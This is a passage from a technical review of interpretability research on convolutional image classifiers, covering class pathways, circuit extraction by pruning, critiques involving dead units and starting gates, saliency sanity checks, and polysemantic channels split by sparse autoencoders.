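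The rise matters more than the scores themselves, because randomly dividing the 50,000 images into 1,000 equal clusters would already give a homogeneity of about 0.44, since a cluster of 50 images can contain at most 50 of the 1,000 classes. We should also expect some of the rise in any good classifier, because its last layers have to separate the classes and the method tunes the gates to reproduce the class probabilities.

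The groupings within a class are harder to explain that way, because their images all share a label. When Wang and colleagues clustered images of the tench, a freshwater fish, by their whole vectors, one cluster mostly showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers squatting with their catch. A third contained awkward cases, including a photograph turned on its side. Images of bald eagles separated into close-ups of heads, single perched birds against a clear background, and one difficult photograph of two distant birds. Pathways therefore vary within a class, depending on pose, framing and whatever else is in the picture.

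Wang and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge such groupings for 100 randomly chosen classes. Four people compared each pair of groupings and picked the one whose clusters looked more consistent. They preferred groupings based on the gates to those based on the network's ordinary final-pooling activations by 52% to 22%, with 26% seeing no difference. Against the gates of an earlier method, the Feedback network, the result was 38% to 35%, a difference too small to separate the two methods with 400 judgements. The first result suggests that the gates capture visual similarity that the final activations miss. But the gates came from every convolutional layer and the activations from only one, so a fairer baseline would have used activations from all the layers.

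### What altered images reveal about the layers

Photographs of one class usually look alike, so it is hard to tell whether a pathway depends on an image's appearance or on the class the network assigns. Adversarial images separate the two, because a program changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice but in a way that makes the network assign the wrong class.

Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel. At each layer, they correlated the altered image's gates with those of the original photograph and with those of 50 real car-wheel images. In the early layers, the altered image's pathway resembled the original cat's. With increasing depth, it diverged from the cat's and came to resemble those of the car wheels. The same thing happened when they altered the photograph without choosing a particular wrong class, and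 VGG-16 classified it as a borzoi, a breed of dog.

So the early part of the pathway depends mainly on the pixels, and the late part mainly on the class that the network is about to give. Images that look similar to a person can therefore follow different late pathways, as the altered cat and the almost identical original do. Some of the late resemblance to car wheels is unavoidable, because something in the network must raise the car-wheel score, but the experiment adds evidence about where this happens. The result is less clear for related classes. When the target was "tiger cat", the two sets of pathways overlapped so much that Wang and colleagues could hardly tell them apart.

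An independent method gives partial support. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, criticise learned gates as slow to compute and sensitive to settings. Their method works backwards from the predicted class. For each selected unit, it multiplies every input by its weight, ranks the products, and keeps the smallest number of connections that together supply at least half of the unit's value. If the products are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the total is 10 and the method keeps the first two. It then repeats this for the units at the other end of those connections until it reaches the image.

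Qiu and colleagues build a path for a whole class by combining the paths of all its correctly classified training images. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, almost all the connections selected for a new, unaltered image were already in the path of its predicted class. The proportion was mostly lower for adversarial images. In AlexNet, a layer-by-layer comparison also showed that unaltered images matched their class path better than adversarial images did. This difference is more informative than the close match for unaltered images, which is weak evidence because a class path that combines thousands of images is large.

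Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, report a result that fits this case less well. They follow individual pixels forward through VGG-16 and describe each image by the share of its area that maps to each of 5,696 channels in 18 convolutional and pooling layers. They compared 400 sets of three images: an original, its adversarial version, and a real image of the class the attack aimed at. The adversarial images were further from the target images than the originals were, although the network assigned the adversarial and target images to the same class. If an adversarial image starts out like its original and ends up like the target, it should be closer to the target overall than the original is. Lyu and colleagues describe individual cases in which the adversarial image gradually approaches the target, but the overall distances suggest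 that the altered pixels also disturb the pathway in ways that match neither class.

### From single images to whole classes

A pathway for one image explains only how the network classified that image, so several groups have looked for the channels or connections that a whole class relies on. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each class, they ranked the filters in each of the last six convolutional layers by average activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score. They kept the top 10% in each of these layers, about 52 of 512 filters, and all the filters in earlier layers.

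Without retraining, the reduced networks recognised on average 98.6% of the images in their own class, but they also accepted 11.0% of the images from the other nine. Given 1,000 images per class, a reduced cat network with these average rates would accept 986 cats and 990 other images, so about half of its cat labels would be wrong. The retained filters are nearly sufficient for detecting the class but much worse at rejecting the others. Yu and colleagues call the paths of different classes almost exclusive, but they do not count how many filters any two classes share.

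*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes an interactive tool of the same name for InceptionV1 that records connections as well as channels. For every image, the tool records the most active channels in each of the nine main layers. It also estimates how strongly each channel influences each channel in the next layer by applying the relevant slice of the filter and taking the largest value in the result. It then keeps the five strongest influences on each later channel. Counting these over more than a million training images gives a weighted graph for each class. Summit then runs personalised PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a point highly if strong links connect it to other important points, and displays the highest-ranked channels.

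The graph for white wolves begins with fur textures, ears and eyes and continues to faces and bodies. The strawberry graph has a few dominant channels in a late layer, while the drum graph has many weaker ones. The tench graph contains a channel for hands holding a fish. Wang and colleagues had found a cluster of anglers in the same class, using a different method and network. Both results probably reflect the training photographs, where people often hold the fish. The results suggest that pathways can reveal what a network has learned to associate with a class, including things outside the object.

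Summit calculates influences using the trained weights, so its graphs are closer to circuits than lists of active channels are. But it records only the largest positive values, which hides inhibition, a central part of the dog-head circuit. The graph can also favour channels that are active on almost every image. Hohman and colleagues label the channels using feature visualisations and do not switch any off in their examples. *ConceptFlow* (2025), which traces pathways between concepts in successive layers, does test removal, and reports that pruning those pathways reduced accuracy more sharply than the other removals it compared.

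### A circuit for each AlexNet category

The most extensive class-level work since then comes from a group at Harvard. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit made up of individual connections for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They extended the method of *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, which extracts circuits for single features.

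In one version of the procedure, Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, score every weight by its contribution to the category's output unit, based on activation and gradient and averaged over a few images. They then set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, starting with the fully connected layers, and adjust the output unit's bias to correct for any overall shift. To test a strawberry circuit, for example, they replace the full network's strawberry score with the circuit's output and leave the other 999 scores unchanged. Circuit substitution accuracy is the rate at which the network then correctly classifies strawberry images, minus the rate at which it misclassifies other images as strawberries.

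Andrade and Konkle's circuits averaged 47.5% substitution accuracy on new images, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. The researchers report an average "sparsity" of 45.3% but do not say whether this is the share kept or removed. In the study with Alvarez, a median of 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's accuracy.

That study also found that accuracy rose as pruning began, peaking at 188% of the original with a median of 13.3% of connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network has to use inhibition to resolve competition between pathways that interfere with each other. But a circuit that does far better than the network it came from has not reproduced the network's behaviour. It may have become a better detector for one category by losing connections that the network needs to compare that category with the others.

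In a successor study from May 2026, *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez prune positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. Their circuits use 6% of the network and are only 2% more accurate than the unpruned version. The two studies do not report identical measures, but the much smaller gain suggests that part of the earlier method's improvement came from upsetting that balance.

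### Shared early layers, more specialised late ones

Most of these studies describe the same arrangement, with early layers serving most classes and later layers divided more by class. In some of them, the method partly builds in this result. Yu and colleagues decided in advance to keep every early filter, so their reduced networks were bound to share them. But they also found that a filter's average activation varied more between classes in the later layers, which is separate evidence for the arrangement. The rise in clustering scores with depth also supports it.

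The 2026 AlexNet circuits are better evidence because the researchers chose how much to prune in each layer based on the measured loss in accuracy. The average circuit kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth, the first fully connected layer. Nearly all of AlexNet's 60 million parameters are in the fully connected layers, so a circuit can keep almost all of the first layer and still use only 6% of the network.

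These shares alone would produce a difference in overlap. Two random selections of 93% have an IoU of about 0.87, and two random selections of 5.2% have one of about 0.03. But the sixth layer also has a structure that chance would not produce. If each circuit had drawn its 5.2% at random, a typical connection would appear in about 52 of the 1,000 circuits, but the actual median is three. The average is still about 52, so at least half the connections appear in three circuits or fewer, and the other half appear in more than 100 each on average. The late layer therefore combines many rarely used connections with a smaller set that many categories share, rather than having a separate route for each class.

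Much of that sharing follows broad categories. When the researchers pooled the circuits for animate and inanimate things, the two groups separated increasingly through the early convolutional layers. In the later fully connected layers, many connections served one group almost exclusively. Qiu and colleagues had found a simpler version of this pattern in LeNet, where the paths of two digits had an average IoU of about 0.5. It was about 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike, while the digit 1 averaged only 0.35 with the others. They also merged class paths in ResNet-50 and found that the number of connections in the merged path grew quickly over the first 50 classes and then more slowly. They attribute this to ImageNet having about 100 basic kinds of object. However, random selections would also add fewer new connections as the merged path grew, so this result is weaker evidence than the overlaps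 between digits.

Overlap still varies widely between pairs of classes, from under 1% to over 99% in Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle's study. Andrade and Konkle found that most pairs of category circuits were highly similar. Lyu and colleagues report a different result for the early layers. The main pathways for six photographs of frogs coincided at shallow layers such as the third and eighth of 18, while those for images from different classes did not. Six images are too few to overturn the usual account, but the result illustrates how an early layer can be available to every class and still respond differently to frogs and ships.

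Vision transformers show a comparable pattern. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that similar classes use similar units. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), circuits found for the same class from different samples of images overlapped with IoUs of 0.6 to 0.8, more than they overlapped with circuits for other classes. These results do not establish anything about convolutional networks.

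The most recent evidence on convolutional networks comes from *Do ResNets Route?* (2026), in which Yan, Chen and colleagues switched the blocks of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on and off in every possible combination, leaving the skip connections in place. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so they ran 256 versions of it on each of 10,000 images. From the outputs, they calculated what each set of blocks contributes jointly, beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. Suppose a class score is 1 with two blocks off, 3 with only the first on, 2 with only the second on and 7 with both on. The first block contributes 2, the second contributes 1, and the two jointly contribute a further 3.

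Yan and colleagues found that the strongest contributions varied between images according to the predicted class, around a core that all images shared. They call this soft routing, because every block runs for every image and only the sizes of the contributions change. They measured whole blocks, which are much coarser than channels, so the analysis can't isolate a circuit for dogs. The smaller contributions still affected the network's decisions, especially in the deeper ResNet-34, so a clean boundary around any pathway is less plausible.

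## The case that pathways are produced by the method

Wang and colleagues called the few channels that preserved VGG-16's answer for an image the critical path. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) repeats this reading and describes each gate as a measure of how critical its channel is. Sceptics accept the accuracy figures but reject the inference that these channels are critical. A network has an enormous number of possible subsets of channels, and a search for a small one that gives the right output may find channels that contributed nothing to that output when the full network ran.

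Khakzar and colleagues made this argument in 2021, and a network of four units is enough to illustrate it. Suppose that units A and B have activations of 2 and 3 on some image, and feed two units in the next layer:

- C = ReLU(B) = 3
- D = ReLU(1.5A − 2B) = ReLU(3 − 6) = 0

The output is C + D = 3. All of it comes from B through C, because B suppresses D to 0. If a search removes B, C falls to 0, but D is no longer suppressed and rises to ReLU(3) = 3, so the output is still 3. The pathway {A, D} therefore keeps half the units and reproduces the output exactly, even though D was inactive in the full network and A had no effect on the output. If A responded to grass and B to a dog's face, this pathway would wrongly suggest that the network had recognised the dog by the grass around it.

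The pathway {B, C} also gives 3, so the output alone can't settle which pathway is right. The usual pruning objective looks for a mask m, with a 1 for each unit kept and a 0 for each unit removed, that minimises

L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)), with at most κ units kept.

Here Φ(x) is the network's output for image x, a is the list of activations, ⊙ multiplies each activation by its entry in the mask, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. The formula has no term for what a unit did before pruning.

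Khakzar and colleagues regard a positive activation in a ReLU network as a sign that a feature is present in the image, and a zero as a sign that it is absent. They call a pathway "an artificial construct" if it includes units that become active only after others are removed. They also prove that a dead unit, one whose activation is zero, has a Shapley value of zero. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages the change in output from adding a unit to every possible combination of the other units in its layer, and adding a dead unit never changes the output.

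The same ambiguity appears in other kinds of network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites an exhaustive search of toy models in which several structurally different circuits all met current standards for a correct explanation.

### Dead units in VGG-16

To find out how badly the pruning objective could go wrong, Khakzar and colleagues designed a greedy search that deliberately looks for irrelevant pathways:

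1. Score every unit by the absolute value of its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output.
2. Remove the units with the lowest scores, but skip any that score zero.
3. Recalculate the scores and repeat until only the chosen share of units is left.

This pruning method keeps dead units, which an ordinary one would remove first because they score zero. The dead units can then become active as the search removes the units around them.

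The researchers ran several methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units. About 69% of the units the greedy search chose had been dead in the full network. The figure for Wang and colleagues' distillation guided routing was about 8% when every gate started at 1. All the pruning methods also selected some dead units when the researchers kept 20% or 1% of the units.

The 69% figure shows that a pathway made up mostly of dead units can satisfy the objective. It provides little evidence about methods in actual use, because nobody would choose this search to explain a network. The relevant figure for Wang and colleagues' results is 8%, which is much less damaging. At that rate, about 34 channels in a pathway of 422 would have been at zero, and the other 388 would have been active.

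The dead-unit objection also can't explain why accuracy fell steeply when Wang and colleagues switched off the few channels with the largest gates. Switching off channels that are already at zero changes nothing, so for many images some of those channels must have been active and affected the network's output.

### The effect of the starting gates

Wang and colleagues started every gate at 1 without discussing why. When Khakzar and colleagues instead started the gates at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways moved further from the originally active units and overlapped less with pathways selected by contribution score. The network, images and objective were the same, so the starting values had a large influence on which pathway the method selected.

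The four-unit network suggests a reason. With a gate of 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B, their activations become 1.8 and 0.9. D is then ReLU(2.7 − 1.8) = 0.9, so it is active before the search adjusts any gates. With both gates at 0.5, D would be ReLU(1.5 − 3) = 0 and would stay inactive. Random gates can therefore activate units because they weaken some inputs more than others, which upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition.

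To see what information the pathways retained, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximised the network's response while restricting it to one pathway at a time. For a photograph of figs, the results were as follows:

| Part of the network used | Generated image |
|---|---|
| Whole network | Features of the fig class |
| All units active on the photograph | An image similar to the original |
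| Top 2% of units by contribution score | The figs from the photograph |
| Pathways from pruning, apart from routing started at 1 | Something like noise |

For a photograph of a bird, the methods also ranked different units highest in the last convolutional layer. Visualisations showed that the contribution methods picked a unit for the bird's eye, and routing started at 1 picked one for feathers. The other methods' top-ranked units had no visible connection with the bird.

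These pictures are less reliable evidence than the counts of dead units. They come from feature visualisation, which can misrepresent what a unit does on photographs, and noise in them might only mean that the image generator works badly on an unusual sub-network. But the pictures, like the overlap figures, differ between routing started at 1 and routing started at random.

Khakzar and colleagues conclude that starting at 1 keeps the method close to the original activations, and that this explains why Wang and colleagues saw meaningful pathways. They therefore criticize those pathways less than they criticize the objective. This is still a problem for the method, because its designers credited the objective with results that came partly from a setting they did not discuss.

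Swapping the example images can also change a circuit substantially, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) found that retraining can change the reported circuit while the network keeps its accuracy.

### Selecting units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting units by how much they contributed to the output in the intact network. They use two contribution scores, where a is a unit's activation and Φ is the output:

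- Taylor score: c = |a × ∂Φ/∂a|
- Integrated gradients: c = a × ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(αa)/∂a dα

The Taylor score uses the gradient at the actual activation, while integrated gradients use the average gradient between zero and that activation. Both multiply the gradient by the activation, so a unit with zero activation scores zero whatever its gradient. The researchers rank all the units in the network together and keep those above a cut-off.

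In the four-unit network, the Taylor scores select the right pathway, {B, C}. The output rises by 1 for every increase of 1 in C or D, so C scores 3 × 1 = 3 and D scores 0 × 1 = 0. B affects the output through C with a gradient of 1, and also scores 3. A feeds only D, which is dead, so A's gradient and score are zero.

With integrated gradients, the result depends on which activations the researcher scales. Khakzar and colleagues compare scores from different layers on the grounds that each layer's scores add up to the output minus what the output would be with that layer at zero. For A and B, this holds if both activations rise from zero together. D then stays at zero, B scores 3 and A scores 0, which gives the correct total of 3. But if B rises alone while A stays at 2, the output starts at 3, falls to 1.5 as B suppresses D, and climbs back to 3 as C rises. The average gradient is zero,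 so B scores 0.

The true effect of ablating B is also zero, because D replaces the lost output exactly. The score of 3 describes B's part in the computation that took place, while the score of 0 describes what the network would lose without B. The two can differ completely when a network has a backup route, so a researcher needs to decide which one makes a pathway "critical" before choosing a score.

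Contribution scores do fix the problem that Khakzar and colleagues identified, because they can't select dead units and don't depend on starting gates. The units selected by the two scores also differ mostly in the earlier layers and become more similar towards the final ones.

However, the count of dead units is not an independent test of the new methods. The way contribution scores are calculated excludes dead units, so these scores were bound to do better than pruning on that measure.

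The exclusion also assumes that zero is the right baseline for a missing feature. Suppose a wheel channel has an average activation of 2 across all images and a weight of −1 to the "dog" score. If its activation is zero on a photograph of a dog, the channel contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero, but it raises the dog score by 2 relative to its average. An explanation of why the network chose "dog" over "car" might reasonably include that channel, but neither contribution score would identify it.

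Contribution scores also don't show whether a pathway is sufficient to produce the network's output. When Khakzar and colleagues reduce the network to a pathway, they hold every unit outside it at its original activation instead of setting it to zero. The output for that image then stays the same whichever units they select, even if they choose them at random. They do this to prove that the reduced network is linear for small changes to the image, provided every unit in the pathway is active. But that property does little to distinguish contribution pathways from others, because dead units also tend to stay in the same state under small changes. The distance to the nearest point where a unit switches on or off is |z| divided by the size of its gradient, where z is its value before ReLU. This distance is above zero for a dead unit too, unless z is exactly zero.

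Setting the outside units to zero would test sufficiency, but it would bring back the original problem. In the Harvard group's AlexNet circuits, for example, setting low-scoring weights to zero can remove inhibition and activate units inside the circuit, even though none of them would have been selected for being dead. Even a good selection rule doesn't guarantee that the selected units will behave as they did before the weights were set to zero.

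### Tests on the pixels

Khakzar and colleagues also argue for their pathways from the parts of the image that the pathways depend on. They map the pixels that matter most by calculating the gradient of the reduced network with respect to each pixel. They then delete the highest-ranked pixels from the images, retrain the network and measure its accuracy. If the map is right, accuracy should drop. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, so a lower number is better.

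| Method | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Taylor score on units | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients on units | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| GradCAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Calculating contributions clearly works better for units than for pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is because a unit responds to a group of related pixels, while deleting a single pixel from an object has little effect.

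They also take the result to confirm that the pathways correspond to critical features of the image. But GradCAM, in the last row of the table, did about as well without selecting a pathway through the network. It weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and combines them into a map. A good map of the important pixels is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right units in every layer.

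### How much overlap chance produces

Similar pathways for two images support recurrence only if they overlap more than they would by chance. Two random selections of 10% of units have an IoU of about 0.05, because on average they share 1% of all units and together cover 19%. If each selection keeps a fraction k of the units, the IoU expected by chance is about k / (2 − k), which is 0.11 for 20% and 0.005 for 1%.

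This calculation casts doubt on a 2018 result. Yu and colleagues called the paths of different classes almost exclusive, but two random sets of 52 filters out of 512 would share only about five, so chance alone would produce near-exclusive paths at that cut-off. The selections were certainly not random, because the reduced networks still recognised their own classes.

Chance can also produce large overlaps, for at least three reasons:

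- Some channels are active on almost every image. Suppose that a method selects 422 of VGG-16's 4,224 channels, and that the same 211 appear in every pathway while the rest are random. Two pathways would share about 222 channels out of 622, an IoU of 0.36. That is seven times the simple chance level, and it carries no information about either image.
- Layers differ in size. If a method picks 50 of 100 channels in one layer and 50 of 900 in another, two random selections have an IoU of about 0.16, although each keeps only 10% of the total.
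- Contribution scores exclude dead units. If the same half of the channels is dead on two images, each 10% selection is really a fifth of the channels available, and the chance level rises from 0.05 to 0.11.

Researchers can allow for these effects by shuffling. Shuffling the selected channels within each layer shows how much overlap to expect by chance, given the number selected there. To account for channels that are always active, researchers can shuffle the class labels among the images and recalculate the overlap within each shuffled class. If the real classes show no more overlap than the shuffled ones, the pathways recur but don't distinguish one kind of image from another.

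### What explanation methods find in untrained networks

A method meant to reveal what a network has learned should give a different result when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original.

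Ordinary gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random. The results for integrated gradients and for gradient multiplied by input were mixed. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The rank correlation with the original map remained substantial for absolute values, but fell to about zero almost immediately for signed values.

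Adebayo and colleagues say the bird is visible because the method multiplies the input by the gradient. If the input stays fixed and the gradient is random, the product still has much of the input's structure. They also analysed a network with a single convolutional layer and found that several methods behaved like edge detectors. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. It is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges whatever the network has learned.

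Later work complicates these results. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception model was near zero once the last layer was randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the paper used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original check, including on a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing or failing on one set of images is not conclusive.

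The check is relevant to pathways because Khakzar and colleagues' contribution scores are also products, in this case of an activation and a gradient. If two units have activations of 10 and 0.1 and random gradients of similar size, the first will nearly always score higher. The Taylor score also takes the absolute value, which discards the signs that changed most clearly in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. When only the upper layers are random, the activations in the lower layers are exactly what they were in the trained network. The formulas therefore suggest that the lower part of a pathway might survive even when the class scores are meaningless, but this is a prediction and not an experimental result.

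Khakzar and colleagues ran the randomisation check on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, and their method passed. But they compared pixel maps, which are gradients, and ordinary gradients had already passed the check without any selection of units. A direct test of the pathways would compare the lists of selected units before and after randomisation, one layer at a time.

### Good subnetworks made of random weights

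Even a network with random, untrained weights can contain a subnetwork that classifies photographs well. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) assigned a score to each weight in such a network and trained only the scores. They used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. The change in each score depended on the product of the weight, the activation it multiplies, and the gradient of the loss at the unit it feeds. An unused weight could return if its score rose high enough.

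For ImageNet, they kept 30% of the weights in a Wide ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with more channels:

| Network | Weights in use | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, 30% of its random weights | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

The best subnetwork matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34. Its random weights were all the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. A subnetwork with weights drawn from a normal distribution reached 67.95%. Accuracy was lowest when the share of weights kept approached 0% or 100%, in the latter case because using every weight left the original random network.

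The subnetwork's ability came entirely from the selection. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights can encode about 61 million bits of information, and the search used the ImageNet labels to make that choice. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports that subnetworks of random weights can also translate text well.

The comparison with pathways has limits. Ramanujan and colleagues searched for one subnetwork that would classify all the images, and trained its scores for 100 passes through the data. Distillation guided routing makes far fewer adjustments, and makes them only to reproduce the network's own answer for a single image. The random-network experiment shows that high accuracy in a selected subnetwork doesn't prove that the full network was using it, since the full random network could not classify the images at all. It doesn't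 show that Wang and colleagues' pathways are illusory.

A necessity test would distinguish the random network from VGG-16. Removing Wang and colleagues' pathways from VGG-16 brought its accuracy close to zero, but removing the selected weights from the random network could hardly reduce its accuracy, which is already at the level of guessing.

### Whether the classes would cluster anyway

Some of the clustering by class that Wang and colleagues found in later layers could result from their objective, which preserves the network's class probabilities. It would take an experiment to confirm this inference and measure how much of the clustering the objective explains.

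If the network labels an image "tench", any pathway for that image has to keep enough of the late channels that support the label. Suppose 60 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer support it, and each pathway keeps a random 40 of those 60. Two such pathways would have an IoU of about 0.5, compared with 0.04 for random selections of 40 from the whole layer. The pathways would cluster together even if the photographs had nothing in common except the label.

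The gates have more than enough capacity to encode the label. A choice of 570 channels out of 4,224 can encode more than 2,000 bits, and identifying one of 1,000 classes takes about ten.

Under this explanation, the clusters can still reflect facts about the network, such as a channel supporting "tench" in the trained weights. But any network that gives different answers for different classes must have some such arrangement, so finding it does little to explain how the network builds up an answer from the image.

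The objective might even explain some of the groups within a class, because it preserves the probabilities of all 1,000 classes. The network may give several other classes a higher probability when a tench is in an angler's hands than when it is alone, and that difference could help separate the gates. Clustering the images by their output probabilities alone would show how much the gates add.

The early layers are the strongest evidence that the objective doesn't fully determine the pathways. When Wang and colleagues altered a cat photograph so that the network would classify it as a car wheel, the target probabilities changed, but the early gates mostly stayed the same.

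Networks trained on shuffled labels would allow a cleaner test, because images with the same label would have no more in common than any others. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks on small image collections until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If the late pathways in one of these networks clustered by label as strongly as in a normal network, the clusters would reflect the labels rather than shared visual content. If they clustered much less, visual similarity would have to account for a good part of the clustering in normal networks.

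A network may not rely on a preference for one class, even when that preference is real. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should study how networks change during training. It describes the selectivity of individual units for particular classes as a side effect of training, although such units once looked like a promising way to interpret networks.

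## Whether single channels in successive layers are the right parts

A circuit made of channels is easy to read if each channel responds to one thing, but many channels respond to several. Some researchers who accept that networks contain circuits therefore think channels are the wrong parts to describe them with. Dividing circuits by layer is also open to doubt, since a circuit that runs neatly from one layer to the next may have that shape because of how engineers wired the network.

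### Channels with several meanings

Olah and colleagues describe channel 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualisations of the channel contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three, so the channel does not seem to be detecting a subtle visual property that they share. A channel that responds to unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. The channels that respond to dogs' heads facing either way are not polysemantic, because left-facing and right-facing heads are two cases of the same thing.

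If a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings, there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections between meanings, and all of them share one grid of weights. Adding a third such channel to the chain makes 125 possible routes. Suppose channel 4e:55, which responds to car fronts and cat faces, had a positive weight to a later channel for cars and foxes. The connection might be useful because car fronts are evidence of cars, while the support that cat faces give to foxes is a side effect. The reverse might also be true, and the weight would look the same.

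Polysemantic channels also make pathway comparisons and ablations harder to interpret. If 4e:55 is in the pathways for photographs of a tabby cat and a sports car, it raises the pathways' IoU even though the photographs activate it for different reasons. Ablating it removes evidence about both cats and cars.

### How features can share channels

Olah and colleagues' explanation is superposition, and their main example is the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over dog channels. One layer earlier, in 4c, a single channel detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so a failure to tell them apart can't explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing channels frees others for more important tasks, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

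Suppose four channels represent six features, and each feature sets a different pair of channels to 1. A later channel takes channels 1 and 2 as input, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. It outputs 2 − 1 = 1 when the feature that activates both channels appears. Each of the other five features activates at most one of them, so the output is 0. But if one feature activates channels 1 and 3 while another activates 2 and 4, the later channel outputs 1 even though its own feature is absent. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of channels n, although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

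If this is right, the car feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels. Olah and colleagues' definition of a circuit already allows this, but the combinations are hard to find. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into pure features or to train networks that never mix them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives some support for the second idea in language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero during training, and the circuits they then found often contained units that matched natural concepts. Training this way makes a new network easier to read but doesn't explain existing ones.

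### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt at unfolding. It leaves the original network unchanged and learns to rewrite a layer's activations x, at one position in the image, as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the feature activations. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the layer has channels, but the penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one input.

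In the four-channel example, the feature that activates the first two channels produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). A dictionary with one entry per channel needs two entries, each with an activation of 1, to reproduce them, for a total of 2. A single entry of length 1 that points equally along both channels needs an activation of only 1.41, so the penalty favours it. The penalty also favours a single entry for dogs and grass if the two nearly always appear together. It favours combinations that are common in the images, whether or not the network represents them as a single feature.

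Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layer. Each autoencoder was trained on 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs. Most positions in a photograph, such as plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

The additional curve detectors that Gorton found in layer 3b are the clearest gain, because they could be tested with drawn curves, as the original ten channels were. The autoencoder also split some existing channels into parts. It separated channel 376 in the same layer, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. In an earlier layer, it split a channel that Olah's group could not categorise into detectors for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrasts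 and more complex edge patterns.

Channel 359, one of the "double curve" channels, split less cleanly, mainly into two detectors for single curves and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the third feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the list of parts depends on the researcher's choice of λ. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples, not a systematic count.

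### Splitting a channel by its inputs

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) keep the channels but divide each polysemantic one into "virtual" channels. For each of the 100 images that activate a channel most, they use activation times gradient to calculate how much every channel in the layer below contributes to that channel's activation. They then group the resulting lists of scores, one per image, with k-means, which assigns each list to the group with the nearest average. A new image goes to the group whose average is closest to its own list.

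For a channel like 4e:55, eye and whisker detectors should score highly on the cat photographs, and headlight detectors on the cars. Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It separated one channel's images into orcas and printed letters, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

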